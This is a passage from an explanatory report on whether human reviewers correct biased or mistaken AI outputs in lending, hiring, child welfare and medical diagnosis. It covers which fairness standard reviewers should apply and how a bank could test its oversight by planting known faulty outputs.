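In these experiments, telling people about a system's pattern of bias helped more than explaining a single output. Explanations alone made decisions less fair, but people who had already seen them made better decisions after also being told about the bias. Telling people about the bias did not reliably improve decisions on its own, and people who knew that the model was unfair to women did little about it.

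A pattern of unequal predictions does not show which individuals the system has wronged. The model in the lending experiment predicted on-time repayment for two women out of five and three men out of five. To equalise the rates, a participant would have to reverse one of the three negative predictions about women, but the approval rates don't show which one. Participants also saw the applicants one at a time, so they couldn't compare the women before choosing.

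Explanations could help here if people used them differently. The applicant with 580 points lost 30 because of her postcode. An employee who knows that the postcode stands in for ethnicity can add the 30 points back, and she gets the loan with 610. An applicant with 540 points would still be refused with 570, so the proxy did not cause that refusal. To do this calculation, the employee needs both the bar showing the input's effect and the knowledge that the input is a proxy. Some participants in the lending experiment had both but did not do the calculation. They agreed that a woman would repay late because the negative bars outweighed the positive ones, although the positive bars would have outweighed the negative ones without the bar for gender or university.

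Software could do the subtraction and show the employee both scores. However, a bank that can calculate a score without the postcode could use that score for everybody and would not need an employee to correct the files one by one. Correcting files by hand makes most sense when the bank buys its system from a supplier and cannot change it.

With a language model there are no bars to subtract, but the bank can run the same application twice, with and without the sentence about religion, and show the employee both decisions. If the model approves one version and refuses the other, the employee has good reason to doubt the refusal, even if the model's paragraph about debt sounds sensible.

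## Whether reviewers correct outputs that breach a standard

An employee may sign a refusal despite having good reason to doubt it. Most research on what reviewers do comes from hiring and lending, where researchers can compare the AI's recommendations with people's final choices. In two large experiments, reviewers accepted discriminatory recommendations, but records from a Danish recruitment company and an American child-welfare hotline are more encouraging.

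### When reviewers know that the AI discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals an unusually good chance to correct a biased AI by telling them about the bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how hard each applicant had worked and how much they had repaid.

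They then trained AI systems to predict these results from applicants' details. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality among other things, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" systems left both out. 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

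Participants could see how the generic AI discriminated. The screen showed a table grading each of an applicant's characteristics, such as two plus signs for "male" and two minus signs for "female", so a professional only had to disregard two lines to correct the fault. The researchers also warned these participants that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and assured the group using the fair AI that relying on it would not.

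The professionals followed both AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, describes a milder effect of the generic AI, which reduced the bias against men overall and reversed it among male professionals. In both reports, the generic AI shifted decisions towards men.

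The results for nationality were different. Without AI, German professionals favoured German applicants, while Italian professionals favoured neither group. The generic AI made people less likely to choose Italians, with a larger effect on the Italian professionals. The fair AI did not change the Germans' preference for Germans. It marked gender and nationality as irrelevant in exactly the same way, so the experiment doesn't explain why only the gender bias fell.

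How well people safeguard against an AI depends on which recommendations they reject, so even people who reject nearly half of its strongest recommendations may be a poor safeguard. Someone who gives the AI a little weight in every decision, regardless of the reasons for its recommendation, passes on a little of its bias each time.

Participants also seem to have taken little notice of the warning, since they rated the generic AI about as fair as the fair one. How much they said they had relied on the AI was not clearly related to how much they had followed it, so a bank would probably learn little by asking its employees whether they defer too much to the system.

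### When no single choice looks wrong

People followed a biased AI much more closely in an American experiment where the candidates were equally good. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. (Lead researcher Kyra Wilson of the University of Washington had no part in *Humanwashing*.) The researchers recruited ordinary Americans online, most of whom had little or no hiring experience.

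For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. A separate group of raters had rated these four as equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him. They also discarded some early shortlists because the simulated AI had recommended candidates in the wrong proportions. Each of the remaining 1,526 shortlists had either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

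Each participant completed one shortlist without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people chose two white candidates |
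|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The results for badly paid jobs were similar, though people followed the severe bias a little less.

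The figure of 90% needs some care, because it counts shortlists and not candidates. If 90.4% of shortlists contain two white candidates and the rest contain one, then on average 1.904 of the two white candidates and 1.096 of the two non-white candidates get an interview. The demographic parity ratio is

(1.096 / 2) / (1.904 / 2) = 0.58.

That is still very unequal. The lowest ratio the task allowed was 0.5, since everyone had to choose at least one candidate from each group.

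The participants had no good reason to overrule the AI in any particular case, because they needed some way to choose between equally qualified people and the AI offered one. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once, so they couldn't have noticed a pattern over many shortlists. The experiment shows what happens when reviewers check only whether each choice is defensible, but it doesn't show that they would have turned down a better candidate because the AI preferred a white one.

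This may partly explain why the American participants followed the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did. But the two experiments also differed in the participants' expertise, their pay and the number of applicants on the screen, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

To see what might weaken the AI's influence, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to reveal whether they associate white people with high status. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped by 13% among those who took the test first. The paper's evidence is weaker. The order of the tasks significantly affected how people treated well-paid and badly paid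 jobs overall, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. People's test scores also didn't predict their choices. If the test helped at all, it may have been just by reminding people of stereotypes.

Some participants said that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices shifted by only 4% on average when the AI severely favoured candidates who fit stereotypes, such as white men for well-paid jobs, but by 49% when it favoured the opposite candidates just as severely. Wilson and colleagues think that people recognised the stereotypical bias more easily. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and relied on what participants said after they had finished.

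### Reviewers who made the lists fairer

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has started each search by showing them 100 recommended candidates, which they can look through or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months to see how recruiters' use of this list affected the balance between women and men.

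Their measure is a version of the demographic parity ratio, which here compares the proportions of available women and men whom the recruiters contact.

| Set of candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |
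| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists and the combination is more than the sum of its parts. The second claim depends on comparing 0.85 with 0.81, which is difficult because nobody assigned vacancies at random. Recruiters chose whether to look at the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill.

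The paper's own figures suggest that the two sets of vacancies differed from the start. Recruiters looked at the list for 63% of vacancies. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for these vacancies and 0.699 for all vacancies together. If *x* is the ratio for the vacancies where recruiters skipped the list, then roughly

0.63 × 0.710 + 0.37 × *x* = 0.699,

so *x* is about 0.68. Before any recruiter had done anything, the AI's picks were already about 0.03 less equal for the skipped vacancies. The gap between the recruiters' final lists is only 0.04. (The paper gives it as 0.063, but that is the gap between the recruiters' searches after seeing the AI's list and those of recruiters who skipped it.) Most of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI could therefore come from the kinds of jobs involved.

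The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI is much better, because it comes from the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.79. Including candidates they found through their own searches raised the ratio to 0.85, closing about half the gap between the AI's figure and full equality.

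It is less clear how they did it. Jobindex hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its search results, so recruiters could not simply pick more women. There are two possible explanations, but both are guesses. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. Alternatively, the AI may have learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos, and may have relied on details that are more common in men's CVs but have little to do with the job. A recruiter who checked only whether candidates suited the vacancy would then remove some of the bias without thinking about gender.

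The measure compares recruiters' choices with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. Part of the imbalance could come from vacancies in trades that employ few women. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was only 0.59 among people whose CVs fell into the electrician category.

Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data. The company has an interest in showing that its recruiters and software work well together. But the paper reports that the software's own picks were the least balanced of all, which reflects poorly on the software.

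Older evidence from child protection also favours reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with a computer-generated risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with what the scores alone would have produced. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation would have been 20% with the scores alone, and was 9% with the staff's decisions.

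A smaller gap doesn't prove that the staff were right about each family. But unlike the loan employee, they had some independent evidence to weigh against the score, because they knew what the caller had alleged and the score didn't include that information.

### Mistakes of fact

Reviewers may often let unfair outputs through because fairness is hard to judge. If so, factual errors should be easier to catch, at least for experts with the evidence in front of them. A trial with physicians gives this idea only limited support.

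Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (37.5% were students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten. In the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the heart sound from a different recording, as an additional clue that something was wrong.

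The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so the physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice, and they did so more than half the time. Half of the physicians had recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these first diagnoses did not fall significantly. They could still recognise the sounds about as well as before, but some gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

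Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. A physician can reject several bad recommendations, one at a time, without concluding that the system is broken. This matters to a hospital because reporting the fault can protect later patients.

The physicians also made the AI worse when it was working well. In the first ten recordings it was right 90% of the time, nine percentage points more often than they were with its help. The Joint Research Centre's professionals did something similar. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who paid back 110 units on average, but the applicants it recommended paid back 120. Without AI the figure was 109, no better than choosing at random. (The comparison may flatter the AI, since the researchers had trained it on the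 same applicants.)

Wilson and colleagues report in *Humanwashing* that a review of more than a hundred experimental studies found the same problem (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person made the results worse where the AI was better than people, but elsewhere the combination did better than either alone.

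This is a demanding comparison. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 cases out of 100, an AI in 90, and the two together in 85. That would count as a loss in the review, though patients would be better off than with the doctor alone. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that human review will remain useful as AI improves. Schlicker and colleagues' trial is more discouraging in one respect. Once the AI became less accurate than the physicians, they did worse with it than they had unaided, although the pattern in the review suggests it should have helped them.

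These studies don't show whether reviewers are better at catching factual errors or unfairness, because none of them gave the same reviewers both kinds of error. They do show that reviewers can miss the two for different reasons. The physicians could hear evidence of each mistake through their headphones, but some trusted the AI over what they heard. The American participants had no such evidence, because each biased shortlist contained only qualified people. The European professionals could see the discrimination in every pair of applicants, but they either failed to ignore the AI's grades for gender and nationality or didn't want to ignore them.

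### Why some reviewers do better

A natural explanation for these results is that good reviewers form their own view. Sterz and colleagues recommend that reviewers do so before seeing the AI's output, but a trial by Schlicker and colleagues does not support this recommendation. The trial randomly assigned physicians to give their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Diagnosing first did not help overall. In the last ten recordings, physicians who diagnosed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, so this gap is weak evidence that diagnosing first does harm.

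The Jobindex recruiters could also search independently for candidates whom the AI had not suggested, and the people they found this way were the most gender-balanced group in the study. A loan employee can only accept or refuse the applicant on the screen. It is reasonable to guess that independent search helps, but the recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, and nobody has run a trial that lets only some reviewers search for alternatives.

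The evidence about time is weaker still. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so we can't tell from their experiment whether more time would have helped. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test it. They also found that the ratio rose with the recruiters' attention. Where recruiters had looked at the AI's list, it was 0.73 for candidates they only saw, 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Closer attention may have made the choices fairer. The women in the results may also have been better matches for the jobs than the men, in which case even a hurried recruiter would have contacted more of them.

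Knowing about a fault was not enough for the European professionals, but every participant who used the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it. The physicians, by contrast, had heard only that the AI's reliability was excellent. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own diagnoses did fall sooner than their trust in the AI, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

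Incentives may explain part of the European result. The professionals earned more from applicants recommended by the generic AI than from those recommended by the fair AI, so avoiding discrimination could cost them money. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. But if money had been the main motive, the professionals should have followed both AIs far more often than they did. The researchers paid everyone by results, so they could not compare these professionals with others whose pay did not depend on results.

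Duke Health's *Comment* says that meaningful oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The European professionals had been told about the discrimination and could choose either applicant in every pair, so they had at least some of the knowledge and all of the authority they needed. They may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear rules for overriding the AI, data for reviewers on their own decisions and continuous monitoring of the results. These are sensible responses to what the professionals said in the interviews, but the experiment did not test any of them.

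## Whose standards a reviewer applies

A bank has to choose which standard its AI system's outputs should meet before it can write clear rules for overriding them. An employee who must keep outputs "aligned with social standards" could follow their own view of what is fair, the employer's policy, the law, or majority opinion in the community. These often lead to the same decision, but the employee most needs guidance when they don't.

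### Four answers for one applicant

Suppose the applicant who sends a fifth of her wages to relatives abroad asks to borrow €10,000. The system recommends refusing the loan because of these payments.

- *The employee's own view* is that the payments show reliability, so the bank should lend her the full amount.
- *The bank's policy* treats such payments as fixed expenses, like rent. This leaves her with too little income, so the employee should refuse.
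- *The law* may forbid the bank to apply that policy. A rule that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage can be unlawful unless the bank can justify it. The bank would have to produce a justification or reassess her without the rule.
- *Most people in the town* might say, if anyone asked them, that the bank should lend her €5,000 and see how she manages.

More information about the applicant would not necessarily settle the matter, because all four answers can start from the same facts.

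In practice, reviewers may put their employer's interests first, even though the law officially takes precedence. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues put the company's interests before their own view of fairness and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but a bank that gives its reviewers no other standard should probably expect them to apply its commercial interest.

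Leaving the matter to each reviewer's conscience has drawbacks too. Before choosing between applicants, the German professionals in the same study tended to say they preferred Germans, and the Italian professionals tended to say they preferred Italians. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on who reviewed the application.

The employee also cannot simply look up what is fair. Corrêa and colleagues found only five mentions of fairness in the 144 pages of the EU's AI Act, and no definition of it in the binding part. The preamble mentions equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity and the avoidance of discriminatory impacts. These give a general direction but don't settle the question of payments to relatives.

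### How far people disagree

Community opinion is harder to apply when people disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. The researchers chose a model without safety filters so that some answers would be objectionable. About three people rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree", so it shows little about how serious the disagreements were.

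Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These percentages come from a statistical model and probably refer to the odds of a higher rating, not to points on the scale.) But members of the same group also disagreed widely. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A bank therefore can't learn what women in general think by adding one woman to a team of male reviewers.

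People also answer differently when they judge on behalf of others. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people rate AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), once for themselves and once for other people.

| Question | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful to you? | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| How harmful to others? | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

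The gap between Black and white raters shrinks from 0.43 to 0.20 when they estimate other people's reactions, so reviewers may agree more if the bank asks them about the community's standard instead of their own. However, every group in the table expected others to find the images more harmful than its own members did. They may have been thinking of the most sensitive viewers. Reviewers who guess at community opinion this way could block outputs that few people would mind.

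People disagree about fairness in lending in more ways, because they have to decide both whom to protect and how. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise, who might themselves apply for credit, to make these decisions. They chose an average of six characteristics by which a credit system should not discriminate. Twenty-one of them chose gender, and fifteen chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most. The most popular measure was whether the decision would stay the same if only the protected characteristic changed. For age, participants tolerated an average deviation of 6% on this measure, compared with the 20% that a common legal benchmark allows for differences in approval rates. The two percentages measure different things, but a bank could meet the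 legal benchmark and still fail by these people's standards.

What people consider fair also depends on why they think groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, most with some technical background, about systems that detect cancer in two racial groups. In one example, a system trained only on the first group was 88% accurate, and one trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined systems, which were 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for the first and 78% for the second. In cases like this, they tended to rate the system that kept the original accuracies as the fairest, although the one with 88% for both was more accurate for the second group and equally accurate for the first. When the separate systems were equally accurate, participants preferred equal results.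 Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original figures as a reference point. If so, lay opinion about fairness can depend on which numbers people see first.

### What an average hides

A bank might try to settle such disagreements by averaging. Suppose ten people rate the offensiveness of two refusal letters from 0 to 4. Eight give the first letter 0 and two give it 4. Eight give the second letter 1 and two give it 0. The averages are

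(8 × 0 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 0.8 and (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8.

The first letter deeply offends two raters, while the second mildly irritates most of them. If the first letter scolds the applicant for "sending money out of the country", those two may be the only raters with family abroad, and so the only ones who might receive such a letter from the bank.

A majority vote would pass the first letter by eight to two without recording how strongly the two objected. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority among the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that voting can also discard things most people accept. If nine people accept one wording and eight accept another, recording only the winner suggests that the second wording was unacceptable.

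How developers combine such ratings matters when they train systems on them. Ali and colleagues trained language models to be less toxic, and the models that learned from every individual rating improved about 53% more than those that learned from majority votes. Part of this advantage may come from having more training data, since there were about three times as many individual ratings as answers.

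Some disagreements should not be preserved, because they arise only when raters are tired or misread the question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that repeated judgements can help separate ambiguous cases from stable differences between people or groups. It recommends recording who disagrees with whom, and about what, before deciding how to act. The bank must still either send the letter or rewrite it, but with this record it would know whose judgement it was overruling.

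### Predicting what most people think

The bank could use language models in place of some of these surveys. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or flirting at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and asked language models to predict the average ratings. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were off by 0.68 points, a smaller error than any participant's. Three later models came closer to the average than at least 96% of participants.

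This comparison favours the models, because they tried to predict the average while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may still know that others do. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting the shared norm. The image ratings give some reason to doubt this, since people's answers changed when the question was about others. But in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people did the same prediction task as the models, and the models still clearly beat the average person.

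The follow-up also found that individual people's estimates were much worse than the models', but averaging them helped dramatically because people made different mistakes. The models tended to make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 gave reading in church 2.73, while Americans gave it 6.43, perhaps because Americans thought of hymns and prayers. Two of the three later models also rated it far too low. An employee who asks another model for a second opinion may therefore get the same error twice. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

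Models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four more recent models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. The survey relied heavily on students, but asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its accuracy.

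Many of these errors may be small in absolute terms. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the similarities between societies are much greater than the differences. But a reviewer needs help where norms differ. When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own picture of the United States. A European bank that asks a model whether a letter is polite, without saying who will receive it, may therefore get an answer based on the model's picture of Americans.

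### The authority to apply a norm

A model that can predict what most people in a town think has no authority to apply their opinion to the loan applicant, just as a pollster who predicts an election perfectly has no authority to appoint the government. Somebody with a mandate has to decide whether the town's opinion should count on this question, hear objections and take responsibility for the result.

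Sometimes the law makes ordinary opinion relevant, for instance when a court asks whether someone took reasonable care. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) uses language models to replicate three studies of how lay people judge such matters, and proposes the models as a tool for estimating those judgements. Such estimates could be useful evidence here, but only because the law already gives ordinary people's views a role.

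Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, a blog post on Strimling and colleagues' study, that knowing a norm is also different from being inclined to follow it. People often break norms they know well, and AI systems can too. A high score at predicting norms is therefore weak evidence that a system's own outputs will respect them.

A widely held norm may itself violate human dignity, which does not depend on what others think of a person. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 60% of the professionals preferred German applicants. A reviewer who adopted this majority preference as the standard would discriminate against Italian applicants.

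Even when all four standards agree, they can permit something that violates human dignity. In the 1960s, many American banks refused to give a married woman credit unless her husband also signed. Bank policy required this, no federal law prohibited it until 1974, and many people, probably including many bank employees, thought it normal. The practice still treated an adult as unable to answer for her own debts.

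### Ways to fix the standard

The interviewed professionals wanted guidance on overriding, and written criteria would provide it. The bank could state, for instance, when payments to relatives count as an expense, so that every employee would treat these payments the same way. The objection is that a few people choose the criteria in advance and impose them on everyone else. Ali and colleagues make this criticism of Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow a written list of principles.

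The AI developer Anthropic has tried consulting the public. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about 1,000 people contributed to a list of 75 principles, only about half of which overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as the original model and was less biased. It therefore matters who writes the criteria, although even 1,000 contributors will not foresee every case.

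A panel could decide the cases that the criteria leave open. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people in three groups of six negotiated how to measure fairness in credit rating. They had no shared favourite, struggled to resolve conflicts and usually compromised by combining several measures, although some measures of fairness are incompatible with one another. Small panels can also easily leave out a minority. If the applicant's community makes up 10% of the population, the chance that a random panel of six includes nobody from it is

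0.9⁶ = 0.53,

or 53%. Reserving two seats would solve that problem, but the other four members could still outvote them.

The bank could instead let the people scored by its system help set the standard. They may know what payments to relatives mean in their community when the bank's staff do not. But participation takes time. Luo and colleagues' participants understood the measures and completed every task, but each needed nearly two hours for a single lending scenario. Applicants' interests may also conflict with those of depositors, or of other borrowers who pay more when loans go bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems generally cannot align equally with everyone's preferences. It also reports a concern that technical methods for accommodating diverse values may distract from inequalities of power. For example, a bank could invite applicants to improve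 the wording of its letters but never let them discuss its lending rules.

Rights can limit the outcome of any of these methods. The bank may not refuse somebody because of her ethnicity, whatever the directors, the panel or most applicants prefer. This protects people who would lose every vote, which is a strong reason to apply rights before the other standards. The objection is that rights are too general to guide a reviewer. People disagree about what they require, and a court may take years to decide whether a particular rule breaches them. Rights also leave many ordinary decisions open. They may stop the bank from holding the applicant's payments to her relatives against her without good reason, but they don't determine whether the employee should lend her €10,000 or €5,000.

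## How to test whether an oversight arrangement works

A bank that has chosen its standards still has to find out whether its employees enforce them. If an auditor asks for evidence that people oversee the loan system, the bank will probably produce the reviewer's name and training certificate, a log of approvals, and perhaps the override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers changed). But the bank could have all of these even if its reviewers stop hardly any bad loan refusals.

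### Why an override rate proves little

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. A checklist turns legal duties into items an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button or whether anyone has told the reviewer about automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them, includes a similar check, in which the assessor confirms that an operator can take control of the system at any time. This is worth confirming, but an operator who can take control may not know when to do so.

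The harm that a missed breach would do seems a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result, which Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest as a possible reason. A sham arrangement can tick every box and so produce a clear result.

The override rate looks more informative, because it describes what reviewers did. Suppose the system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 breach the bank's standard. The employee catches 30 of these but also wrongly overrides 48 of the 950 sound outputs. The override rate is

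(30 + 48) / 1,000 = 7.8%.

A colleague who overrode 78 outputs at random would have the same rate, but would on average catch only

78 × 50 / 1,000 = 3.9 breaches.

| | Employee | Colleague who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Breaches caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | about 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Sound outputs wrongly overridden | 48 of 950 (5%) | about 74 of 950 (8%) |

A very low override rate is also ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the system is good or the review is "ceremonial". Setting a target override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by overriding outputs regardless of their quality.

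The bank therefore needs both the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell breaches from sound outputs from their willingness to override. In its simplest version, the suspicion that files arouse follows one bell curve for breaches and another, equally wide, for sound outputs. The distance between the two curves, called *d′*, measures the reviewer's discernment. For the employee it is

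*d′* = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.89,

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the colleague who overrides at random it is zero.

Suppose a manager then tells the employee to be more suspicious, and the employee catches 40 of the 50 breaches. If *d′* stays the same, the number of wrong overrides rises from 48 to about 139. The catch rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the employee is no better at telling breaches from acceptable outputs.

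### Planting known breaches

Calculating these rates requires knowing which outputs were breaches. Experts could re-examine ordinary files, but if 5% are breaches, they would need to read about 1,840 files to find 92. A seeded test takes less work, because the bank places known faulty outputs among real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Kasneci and Kasneci include this count among their indicators of whether oversight is real. *Human review*, an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK regulator, suggests a similar exercise, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

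Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of breast cancer screening, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, is a useful model. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

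| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and no log of approvals could have revealed this.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the figures may not apply to ordinary hospital work, partly because the AI was simulated. Thirty percent of the later suggestions were wrong, a high error rate for a system that anyone would put into use. The 27 radiologists' 324 judgements about wrong suggestions also concerned only 12 mammograms, so a few unusually difficult ones could have affected the results considerably.

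A bank could adapt the method as follows:

1. Staff who do not review loans write faulty outputs of the kinds the bank most wants to stop. Each comes with the information a reviewer would have about a real case, and no more.
2. They mix these into the ordinary work over several weeks, along with files that experts have confirmed as sound. Reviewers know that tests take place, but not which files are tests.
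3. They score noticing a fault and dealing with it separately. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, did something similar by scoring the rating of an image independently of the recommended treatment.
4. Software removes every test file before it can affect a customer, and reviewers later learn what they missed.

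How many faulty files the bank needs depends on how precise an answer it wants. For an expected catch rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

With a catch rate near 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives

*n* = 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.

Halving the margin of error from ten points to five takes four times as many files, about 369 instead of 92. An employee who reviews 300 files a day reviews roughly 18,000 in a quarter, so 92 extra files would hardly be noticeable.

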